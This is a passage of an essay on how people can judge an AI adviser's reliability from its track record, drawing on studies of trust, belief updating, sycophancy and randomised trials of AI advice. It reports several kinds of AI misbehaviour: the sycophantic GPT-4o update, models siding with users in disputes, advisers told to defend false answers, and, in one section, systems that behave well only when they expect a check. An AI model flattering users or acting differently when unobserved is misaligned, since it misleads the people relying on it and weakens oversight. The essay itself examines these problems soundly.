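Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent. The gap existed before people had seen any results. In the first conversation, 83 per cent of people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. On the last question, the figure for the AI was 90 per cent after four correct answers, which was not a reliable increase from 83, and 55 per cent after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that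 trust in AI advisers starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last, which inflated the starting figure. When Jones and colleagues compared only conversations in which it was right about half the time, the starting figure fell to 74 per cent. From there, the figure rose 16 points for an AI with a perfect record and fell 19 points for one with a mixed record. Good results may well build some trust, though the researchers had not planned this comparison and the gain became uncertain when they calculated it another way. But about three people in four were willing to give up an answer they felt sure about because an AI system with no record argued against it.

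A good record did little for the human advisers, but this doesn't show that people ignore human track records. The experimenters told these advisers which answer to defend, and many did not understand the subject. One argued that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A poor explanation could easily have kept an adviser from getting any credit for a right answer.

### Mistaken or misleading

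At the end, participants rated how likely it was that any false statements were honest errors and how likely it was that the adviser had been told to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser scored 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deception, and the half-right adviser scored 4.9 for both. Participants could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was error or deception. The adviser had instructions to mislead and could have answered the questions correctly without them.

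A careful student could have inferred a little more. An adviser who guessed would get four two-option questions wrong in a row only one time in 16, while one that set out to mislead could do it every time. But many of the questions had tempting wrong answers, so an honest adviser with the usual misconceptions might also have failed repeatedly. The distinction matters because an honest adviser and a misleading one will make errors on different questions. If the shop owner's AI system misreads a lease, she has some reason to doubt it on other leases. If the system's owner has designed it to favour one letting agency, it could be accurate about everything except that agency's properties, and a good record on other questions would give her no evidence about its advice on those.

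### How far the findings reach

Experiments 1 to 3 used undergraduates at a single American university. The adults in Experiment 4 were 37 on average, but all of them received feedback, so the evidence about what happens without it comes entirely from students. They had no money at stake, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up. A shop owner with £200,000 at stake would probably think harder and could search the web.

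The adviser was also unusual in being instructed to defend false answers. An ordinary AI system doesn't normally have such instructions, and it may express doubt or back down when a user objects. These differences make the percentages a poor guide to how often people follow bad advice in daily life. They affect the comparison between feedback and no feedback less, since the same kind of adviser argued about the same questions in both conditions.

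### How far each result moves people

The Jones experiments mainly recorded what people did. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) also measured how reliable people thought the AI was. They gave 240 American adults ten questions on each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let a simulated AI do it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on trips and 90 per cent on pictures.

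To judge these estimates, Biswas and colleagues needed a standard for how far a belief should move. They treated a person's starting belief as if it rested on a number of earlier results:

new estimate = (*S* × starting belief + right answers) / (*S* + all answers)

*S* is the number of imaginary earlier results, so the larger it is, the less new results change the belief. The uniform prior used earlier has an *S* of 2 and a starting belief of 50 per cent. The researchers worked out each person's *S* by asking beforehand what the person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone starts at 70 per cent with an *S* of 10. One wrong answer should lower the estimate to 64 per cent, and one right answer should raise it to 73 per cent. From the same start, ten grammar questions with three right answers should lower it to 50 per cent.

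On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this rule required, so the person in the example would finish at roughly 60 per cent. People also carried some of their belief from one task into the next, which is a separate problem.

The average combines two different kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 estimates did not change after the latest result. Those that did change moved by about 95 per cent of what the rule required, compared with 49 per cent for all estimates. So people mostly left the slider alone, but when they moved it, they moved it about the right distance. The 95 per cent figure should be read with some caution, because selecting only the estimates that moved is bound to make people look more responsive. An unchanged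 estimate also doesn't prove an unchanged belief, as Biswas and colleagues accept. Someone whose belief rose from 70 to 73 per cent might not have bothered to report it.

Still, the people who never moved the slider in 30 questions missed the AI's actual score by an average of 30 percentage points in their final estimates, even though they had seen results as surprising as everyone else's. The others also did poorly, missing by 21 points. Anyone who had counted the right answers in each set of ten would have made no error. This is a good argument for keeping a written tally, even when every result is immediate and clear.

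### Advice of unknown accuracy

People have even less information for judging an AI system when they learn neither how accurate it is nor whether its last answer was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this situation with 377 Americans and 160 photographs of faces. ("DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their estimate. They went on to the next face without learning the person's age.

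The AI was right about 76 per cent of the faces. A participant's estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 50 per cent. By that measure, participants were right 62 per cent of the time before the advice and 66 per cent after it. On average, they would have done better by adopting the AI's answer every time.

How much people changed their estimates depended heavily on where they started. People who had put the chance of "over 21" between 40 and 50 per cent raised it by about 8 points when the AI disagreed. Those who had put it at 10 per cent or less raised it from an average of 2.5 per cent to 32 per cent. Updating by the likelihood ratio would produce almost the reverse pattern. The AI recommended "over 21" for 83 per cent of people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were not, a ratio of about 2.8. That should raise an estimate of 45 per cent to 69 per cent, but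 an estimate of 2.5 per cent to only about 7 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent of the participant's. Both judged the same photograph, and a teenager who looks 30 could mislead either, so the ideal movement was probably smaller. People who are nearly certain are also often wrong, so a large change of mind may have been sensible. Still, many participants who were unsure, and had the most to gain from the advice, seem to have made little use of it.

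Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was, and repeated its success rates for each age group alongside every recommendation. This made little difference to how far people moved towards the AI's recommendations. Afterwards, the informed group estimated that the AI had been right 68 per cent of the time on average, and the uninformed group estimated 67 per cent. People also didn't treat the advice differently as the 160 rounds went on. Without seeing results, they seem to have learned little about how to use the AI, even after long experience with it.

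### Why everyday advice often comes without feedback

Jones and colleagues argue that ordinary use is closer to their experiments without feedback, for three reasons. Results may come late, as with advice on investments, diet or careers. They may have many causes, as when someone fails to get a job after using an AI system to prepare the application. Or they may never come, as with most questions about history, politics or a quarrel between friends.

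When results are slow to arrive, users can act on a lot of bad advice before they learn that it is bad. If the shop owner asks one question a week about matters that take a year to settle, she will have acted on about 50 answers before she sees the first result.

People can easily learn the wrong lesson from results that have many causes. The shop owner might rearrange her window on the AI system's advice in late November and see sales rise in December, as they do every year. Christmas shopping would have raised sales just as much whatever the window looked like.

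Missing results can make an adviser look better than it is, because people may assume advice was right if they never hear otherwise. Suppose an AI system gives the shop owner 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and she finds out about only five of the errors. She may not discover a misread break clause, for example, until she tries to end her lease early. If she counts the other 95 answers as correct, she will think the system is 95 per cent reliable when the true figure is 80.

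Biswas and colleagues point out that people can often check an AI system's work by running the code it wrote or following up its citations. Jones and colleagues tested only authoritative feedback and no feedback, but a good deal of feedback fits neither condition. For example, a neighbour may say the AI system was wrong about business rates but be wrong himself. Their experiments don't show how much people learn from a source like this.

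The shop owner can at least avoid counting a lack of feedback as success. If she has never been able to check an answer, she should log it as "unknown" and leave it out when she works out how often the system has been right.

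## Why a good record may not carry over to the next question

Suppose the shop owner has kept an accurate log for two years, and 92 of the 100 answers she scored were right. This is a good record, and she has read it correctly, but it could still give her far too much confidence in the advice to sign the lease.

### Which earlier questions to count

Sixty of the answers were about recipes and emails, and 59 of those were right. Thirty were about the shop's equipment and stock, and 27 were right. The other ten were about legal documents, and six were right, including the only two about commercial leases.

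To estimate how reliable the lease advice is, she has to choose a reference class, the set of earlier questions she considers similar to this one. With the uniform prior used earlier, her choice greatly affects the estimate.

| Earlier questions she counts | Right answers | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 92 of 100 | 91% | 85–96% |
| Questions about the shop | 33 of 40 | 81% | 68–91% |
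| Questions about legal documents | 6 of 10 | 58% | 31–83% |
| Questions about commercial leases | 2 of 2 | 75% | 29–99% |

All four rows are correct counts. The first has the most results, but they mainly concern recipes and emails, and a system can be excellent at those and still be poor at leases. Unlike a recipe for leek soup, which is much the same everywhere, the right answer about a lease can depend on the country, the street and a single word in clause 14. The last row is closest to her question, but it has only two results, which a system of almost any reliability could produce.

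Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief that it is a maple seems justified, but it is unclear which process has to be reliable. She formed the belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and by recognising the typical look of maple leaves, which is more reliable. She also formed it by judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails but worked here because the obstruction was a pane of glass.

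Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the relevant process, and they argue that nobody has one. Everyday categories are too broad. From a quick glance, you can know that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. Choosing case by case doesn't help either. They compare it to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then looking at each winner to find out what that type was.

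Michael Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism, because it arises whenever someone defends a belief by citing the reliability of the method behind it. Conee (2013) replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* that reliabilism has a generality problem of its own. The shop owner doesn't have to settle that dispute, but if she cites her log as a reason to believe the lease advice, she is doing what Bishop describes.

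The horse race also suggests that she should choose the class before counting. If she sees the scores first, she can easily persuade herself that the relevant class is the one with the score she hoped for. She can then calculate the score for a few other reasonable classes. Her choice would hardly matter if they all came to about 90 per cent, but here they range from 58 to 91 per cent, so the log does not settle the question.

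### Extrapolating from one task to another

Most users have no log and judge what a system can do from a handful of answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such judgments. Participants first estimated the chance that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

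For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. But when people did extrapolate, they were often wrong. Llama-2, a model from Meta, solved a puzzle about where one player on a football team ended up, then failed a nearly identical puzzle about her teammate. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not say which of two simple scenarios was clearly morally wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

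Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably now solve these puzzles, but the underlying problem is more general. Vafa and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who learns the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic and get every answer right. Someone who sees the second model solve hard problems may assume that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, a third of her answers will be wrong, even though her model is more capable.

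The researchers found some evidence of this in real models. They scored eight of them on how well people's expectations would match their performance. A model gained credit when people were confident about questions it got right and doubtful about questions it got wrong. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57. For a user who insists on being 99 per cent sure, doubt about wrong answers counted 99 times as much as confidence in right ones, and GPT-4 came last. But the eight scores then differed very little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the survey responses, since nobody in the survey judged GPT-4 by name.

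Biswas and colleagues observed extrapolation more directly in their experiment with grammar, day trips and pictures. When a person's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate on the next task was about 3 points higher, or just over 4 in a simpler analysis. Participants who knew more about AI started out slightly more optimistic.

Some carry-over between unrelated tasks seems reasonable, because participants knew that the same system was doing all three tasks, and a system that does one thing well may well be good at others. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. The size of the carry-over is harder to defend when a system's abilities are very uneven. On average, a person who rated the AI at 90 per cent on pictures would start the grammar task 9 points more optimistic than someone who had rated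 it at 60, although the AI then got seven in ten sentences wrong.

These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. The study's estimates imply that a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of doing so by about 21 per cent, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14 per cent. The shop owner thinks highly of the system because of its emails and has very little confidence in her own knowledge of leases. If she follows this pattern, she would be especially willing to hand over the lease decision, where she has the least record to go on. She could counter this a little by writing down a separate estimate of the system's accuracy for each new kind of question before she sees an answer.

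### When the adviser changes but the name doesn't

Even a record on the right kind of question may come from a system that no longer exists. A developer can replace the model behind a product, change its instructions or let it use details saved from earlier conversations, all without changing the product's name.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model's behaviour changed within days while its name stayed the same. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions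 that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked ChatGPT for advice every day during this period could have received it from three versions of GPT-4o: the original, the update, and the update with a new system prompt.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it to users in advance. Its automated tests did not reveal the problem, and people who tried the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

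A long record can hide this kind of change. Suppose the old version of a system was right 90 times out of 100, and the new one has been right 14 times out of 20. The combined score is 104 out of 120, or 87 per cent, which looks like a small dip. The new version's results alone give an estimate of 68 per cent. The shop owner could compromise by counting each old result as a tenth of a new one, which gives her 23 right answers out of 30 and an estimate of 75 per cent. But the tenth is a guess about how similar the new version is to the old one, and she may have no good way to make it. An update can also improve a system, and then her old results would make her too cautious.

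Stored memory can change the advice that one user gets without changing it for others. OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If the system has stored that the shop owner loves her street and dreads moving, it may answer her question about the lease differently from how it would answer a stranger, and from how it would have answered her two years ago. Noting the date and the model's full name beside each answer will help her find some of these changes. She can also note any sudden shift in tone or in how often the system agrees with her, since some changes may not be announced. If the product allows it, she can ask important questions with memory switched off.

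### When approval passes for success

One likely cause of the GPT-4o problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The shop owner's log would have the same fault if she counted answers as successes because she liked them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people judge advice that takes their side. In one experiment, 800 American adults each recalled a real conflict, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The model's hidden instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The model had to treat the actions of some participants, chosen at random, as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable",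 and the actions of the others as the opposite.

In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the writer in the wrong. Each then read one AI reply, which either supported the writer or agreed with the community. The table shows how ratings differed when the AI supported the writer.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Their own dispute |
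|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The competence ratings matter most for a user's record of the AI's past advice. Participants rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the AI was. They were randomly assigned to a version, so the people it supported were no more likely to be right than the people it opposed, but they still rated it as more competent. The two groups called it "objective" or "fair" about equally often, so those descriptions did not show whether it had simply taken the participant's side.

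The replies also had some effect on behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the supportive one. But Cheng and colleagues did not check afterwards whether anyone made up with a real friend or relative.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser. They compared an AI that supported people with one that condemned them, so some of the difference in trust may come from a dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version was hard to design because people often took "neutral" replies as support. This matters less for a user's log, because liking support and disliking criticism would both make the scores depend on something other than accuracy.

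Ordinary AI systems have given the same sort of support without special instructions. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the writer. Across the models, the AI sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Doubting AI gives people little protection. In a third experiment, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much as one they believed a person had written.

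Suppose the shop owner has refused a customer a refund and asks the system whether she was right. If it says she was, and she feels better and writes "good advice" in her log, she has recorded her relief. A better test would be what the small claims court decides if the customer sues. She can also check how much the answer dealt with the customer's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

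### Advice that passed the user's own filter

People usually see results only for the advice they followed, and they don't choose that advice at random. The shop owner sensibly ignores answers that look silly to her, so a log of the advice she followed measures the system and her judgment together.

Suppose the system gives her 100 answers about stock, of which 70 are right. She knows the trade well enough to spot 20 of the 30 wrong answers, and rejects those. She follows the other 80, and 70 of them turn out well, so the success rate in her log is 87.5 per cent. On leases she can't spot any mistakes. Even if the system is as good on leases as on stock, only 70 per cent of the lease advice she follows will be right.

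The gap between the system's accuracy and a user's results will be largest for people who are good at their jobs, because they filter out the most errors in their own field. They may then trust the system too much in a field where they can't filter out any. If the shop owner finds from her log that many of the answers she rejected were wrong, she will know that the system is less accurate than her results suggest, but she still won't be able to filter its answers about leases.

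### Fifty small gains and one large loss

A record of right and wrong answers also leaves out how much each one was worth. Suppose the shop owner's neighbour, who runs a café, asks an AI system to check his supplier contracts instead of paying a solicitor £150 for each. The first 50 cause no trouble, and he has saved £7,500. The next one contains a personal guarantee, a promise to pay the café's debts himself if the business can't. The system misses it, though a solicitor would have caught it. The café has a bad winter, the supplier calls in the guarantee, and he loses £40,000.

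The system was right about 50 contracts out of 51, or 98 per cent. He is £32,500 worse off for using it.

He could have worked out in advance how reliable it needed to be. If the system makes such a mistake with probability *f*, his average gain per contract is

average gain = (1 − *f*) × £150 − *f* × £40,000

This is zero when *f* is about 1 in 268. If the system makes the mistake more often than that, he should expect to lose money by using it. His 50 clean results were far too few to show that *f* is lower, since by the 3/*n* rule he would have needed about 800.

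Such a poor bargain can go unnoticed for many contracts. If the system misses a guarantee once in every 100 contracts, he loses about £250 per contract on average, yet there is a 60 per cent chance that his first 50 all go well. Most people in his position would therefore have a perfect record after 50 contracts and a growing belief that solicitors are a waste of money.

For each answer, he needed to record the most he could lose if it was wrong. Recording only actual gains and losses would not have saved him, because there was no loss to record until the disaster. The maximum loss was in the contract before he signed, although a novice may not recognise it. Knowing this would at least have shown him that the fifty-first contract did not belong in the same reference class as the other 50. Refusing to sign any guarantee above, say, £2,000 would also have limited the damage, without requiring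 him to know how reliable the system was.

### When the adviser can tell which answers people will check

So far we have assumed that the system is equally likely to be right whether or not anyone can check its answer. If that is false, a record built from checkable questions may be almost worthless for judging its answers to uncheckable ones.

In *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber imagines an AI adviser that tells the truth 99 per cent of the time and gives a biased answer the other 1 per cent, at moments that matter. He compares it to a scheming vizier and to a fraudster who spends months earning a victim's trust before taking the money. A user who judged the adviser by counting its right answers would think it excellent until one of those moments came.

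Checking more answers may not help a user tell an honest adviser from a misleading one. Suppose an honest adviser is right 95 per cent of the time on every kind of question, while a misleading one is right 95 per cent of the time when it predicts a check and 75 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it predicts every check, both advisers are equally likely to get a checked question right. The likelihood ratio for each right answer is then 1, so even a thousand of them would not change the user's odds that the adviser is honest.

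| How often the misleading adviser recognises a check | Its accuracy on the questions the user checks | Typical honest record needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | About 21 results |
| Nine times in ten | 93% | About 880 results |
| Always | 95% | No number is enough |

The last column assumes that the user starts with even odds and that the adviser is honest. The same honest answers are strong evidence in the first row and useless in the last. Their value depends on how well a misleading adviser could have predicted the checks, which the user can't learn from her score.

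Researchers have found that some AI systems can often tell tests from ordinary use and sometimes behave differently when they can. A system giving everyday advice may not even need that ability, because the wording of a question shows whether the user will find out soon if the answer was right, as with a card terminal, or much later, as with a five-year lease.

The difference can also arise without a plan to deceive. If a developer trains a system with correct answers where they exist and with people's approval where they don't, it may become accurate on the first kind of question and merely pleasing on the second. The shop owner would see the same excellent record on card terminals either way. She would learn more from an answer she had thought she couldn't check but later checked by chance, for example because a neighbour turned out to have signed the same lease. One such discovery proves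 little, but several errors found this way would be a warning that the system may be less reliable on such questions than her ordinary record suggests.

### The case for extending trust

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, is much more hopeful about what a demonstrated record could justify. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, he and his host, Rob Wiblin, discuss AI advisers that are far better than people at judging difficult questions. Many of the most important questions societies face are now in the "realm of subjective judgement", with no agreed way to answer them. If evaluations and methods for examining how models work inside could show which systems give consistently trustworthy advice, people might accept at least a best guess on many more of these questions. A politician who ignored that advice might then look as irresponsible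 as a company that made up its accounts.

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks governments should have spent at least ten times as much on producing vaccines before trials had shown which ones worked. No minister could have checked this advice before acting on it, and a minister who paid for a useless vaccine would have looked foolish. Shulman argues that if everyone had known the adviser to be reliable, ignoring its advice and being wrong would have been more embarrassing.

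A record justifies that kind of trust only if success on questions with known answers is evidence about questions without them. There are good reasons to think it is. Everyone who relies on experience makes a similar inference, because they haven't yet seen the answer to the next question. It is reasonable to trust astronomers about an eclipse in 2130, even though most people alive now won't live to check. And if a system succeeded in medicine, engineering, law and economics, its record would be hard to explain by luck or narrow expertise. The wider the range of its successes, the more plausible it is that they come from some general ability.

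The argument works only if the unchecked questions require that same ability. This is plausible for eclipses, since the same astronomy predicts next year's eclipses and next century's. It is less plausible for the shop owner's question of whether to give up flexibility for security, because the answer depends partly on what she values. Even many correct eclipse predictions or diagnoses would not show that a system weighs those values as she would. Shulman's vaccine example falls between the two, since it involves forecasts that someone could score later but also a judgment about how much a government should pay to save lives.

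The argument must also assume that the system behaves the same way where nobody can check. In referring to the inner workings of models, Shulman concedes that results alone may not be enough. If researchers could show that a system reaches its checkable and uncheckable answers in the same way, whether or not it predicts a check, the record would be much better evidence. Goldhaber similarly wants developers to set out structured arguments for why people can trust an adviser in a given setting, and public institutions to verify them. He is optimistic that this is possible, but it is work for laboratories and regulators, and a shop owner with a log cannot do it.

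Researchers could test part of the argument directly by asking a system for several hundred forecasts that nobody can check for three years, such as the rents on particular streets, and then comparing their accuracy with the system's accuracy on questions that people can check today. A close match would be evidence that reliability carries over, at least to other forecasts. A longer delay would make the test more like the decisions for which people most need advice, but after three years the developer will quite possibly have replaced the system that made the forecasts.

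## Results measured across many users

The shop owner can't tell from her log how much her December sales would have risen if she had left her window alone. Nobody can observe the same December both with and without the change, but researchers can estimate the average difference by comparing many shops in a randomised trial.

Suppose researchers recruit 400 shops and randomly choose 200 to get AI advice about their window displays. Sales rise by an average of 30 per cent in those shops and 28 per cent in the others. All 400 traded through the same Christmas season, and the random choice makes it likely that the two groups had similar owners and streets. The best estimate is therefore that the advice added two percentage points. An owner who took the advice would see only the rise in their own sales and could not tell how much of it came from the advice.

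If the owners had chosen whether to use AI, the keenest might have signed up, and they would probably have sold more anyway. Drawing lots prevents this, but the value of the result also depends on what the researchers compare and measure. They might compare the advice with no advice, a web search or a professional. They might measure sales, or only how much the owners liked the advice. They also need to follow the owners for long enough, since a new window might raise sales for a fortnight and then stop working.

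Trials must be large to detect small benefits. If good advice raises the success rate from 60 to 65 per cent, researchers need about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard.

### Three trials of AI advice

Researchers have run such trials on medical, personal and business advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient and what to do about it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured well-being after conversations about health, careers or relationships. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues,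 2024) tracked the revenue and profits of small businesses in Kenya that researchers had given an AI assistant.

| | Bean and colleagues | Luettgau and colleagues | Otis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,298 UK adults | 2,302 UK adults | 640 business owners in Kenya |
| AI system | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, in August–October 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | GPT-4, in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Used whatever they would normally use at home | Chatted with an AI system about hobbies | Received a business guide |
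| Outcome | Match with doctors' answers | Self-reported well-being | Self-reported revenue and profits |
| Follow-up | None | Two to three weeks | Two months |

All of these models are now more than two years old.

### The model alone and the people who use it

For the medical trial, three doctors wrote ten cases, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each case, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a case as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Bean and colleagues gave the same cases directly to the models.

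On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the best course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the best course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The comparison group, who mostly used search engines or went straight to sites such as the National Health Service's, chose the best course of action about as often as the people who used the models, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

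The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they worked alone, but in only about 69% when they were talking to a participant. Fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. In two conversations, people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this case were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room. The other had added that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to get emergency care. A patient who doesn't know that this detail matters can easily leave it out. Similarly, the shop owner might not think to tell the AI system that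 she hopes to sell her business in two years, although this could change the advice about a five-year lease.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct. As one would expect of novices, they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

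The gap between 95 and 35 probably overstates how much accuracy fell because users were involved. The models received a full description written by doctors, which no patient at home would have. An answer also counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The comparison between people with and without AI is fairer, because both groups read the same cases and were scored the same way. In that comparison, people with access to a model did no better than people without it, even though the models usually gave a correct answer on their own.

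The participants were not actually ill, and real pain or fear could make people more careful or less. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether their users would benefit. They also tried replacing the participants with an AI system that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but their scores on particular cases did not predict how real people did on those cases.

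### Following advice and benefiting from it

In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, participants chose to discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice. They were about as likely to follow it when the stakes were high as when they were low. Among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

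People who discussed a personal problem and followed the advice were no better off than people who discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the hobby group. At the follow-up, there was no clear difference between the groups.

People who followed the AI system's advice improved more than people who did not, but the researchers could not tell whether following it had caused the improvement, because they had not randomly assigned anyone to follow it. In the comparison group, people who talked about hobbies and followed the system's suggestions about those also improved more than people who did not follow them. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated, or more inclined to report that things are going well. Without the comparison group, the advice would have looked helpful, and a company could truthfully advertise that people who followed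 it improved more.

Without the comparison group, it would also be easy to blame the advice for harm it may not have caused. Roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, whether they had asked for advice or talked about hobbies. Someone who got worse after asking an AI system about a divorce might still reasonably blame the advice, and the trial can't rule that out for any individual.

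Luettgau and colleagues did not include a group who had no conversation, so they could not tell whether both kinds of conversation helped equally or neither did. Well-being is also a broad measure, and advice to ask for a pay rise could be excellent without making anyone happier within three weeks. The system was also safer than an ordinary chatbot, because a second program blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

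In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer system, ChatGPT-5.5. Each person decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with the AI system, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. People rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human one. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. With about 150 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out that AI advice reduced donations by as much as £10.

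In this trial, the model also answered differently when asked directly than when advising participants. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's point of view. There is no correct donation, so the experiment doesn't show which advice was better. But testing the model only by asking it directly would have given the wrong idea of what it told participants.

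### Business advice that helped some and hurt others

The business owners in the Kenyan trial ran everything from poultry farms to internet cafés. Otis and colleagues gave 322 of them free access through WhatsApp to an assistant based on GPT-4, which answered most questions with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a guide for small businesses, but only one person in the trial mentioned it when describing changes to their business. In effect, the trial compared the assistant with a guide that hardly anyone used. Forty-seven of the owners given access to the assistant never sent it a message, so the trial measured the effect of having access, which may differ from the effect of using it.

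On average, access to the assistant made no clear difference to an index combining revenue and profits. The researchers had also planned in advance to compare businesses that had been performing above the median with those below it. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse, while it may have made the stronger ones do over 15 per cent better.

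The evidence of harm to weaker businesses is firmer than the evidence of benefit to stronger ones. In the 2024 working paper, the estimated effect on weaker businesses was −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to −0.03. For stronger businesses it was 0.19, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38, which includes zero.

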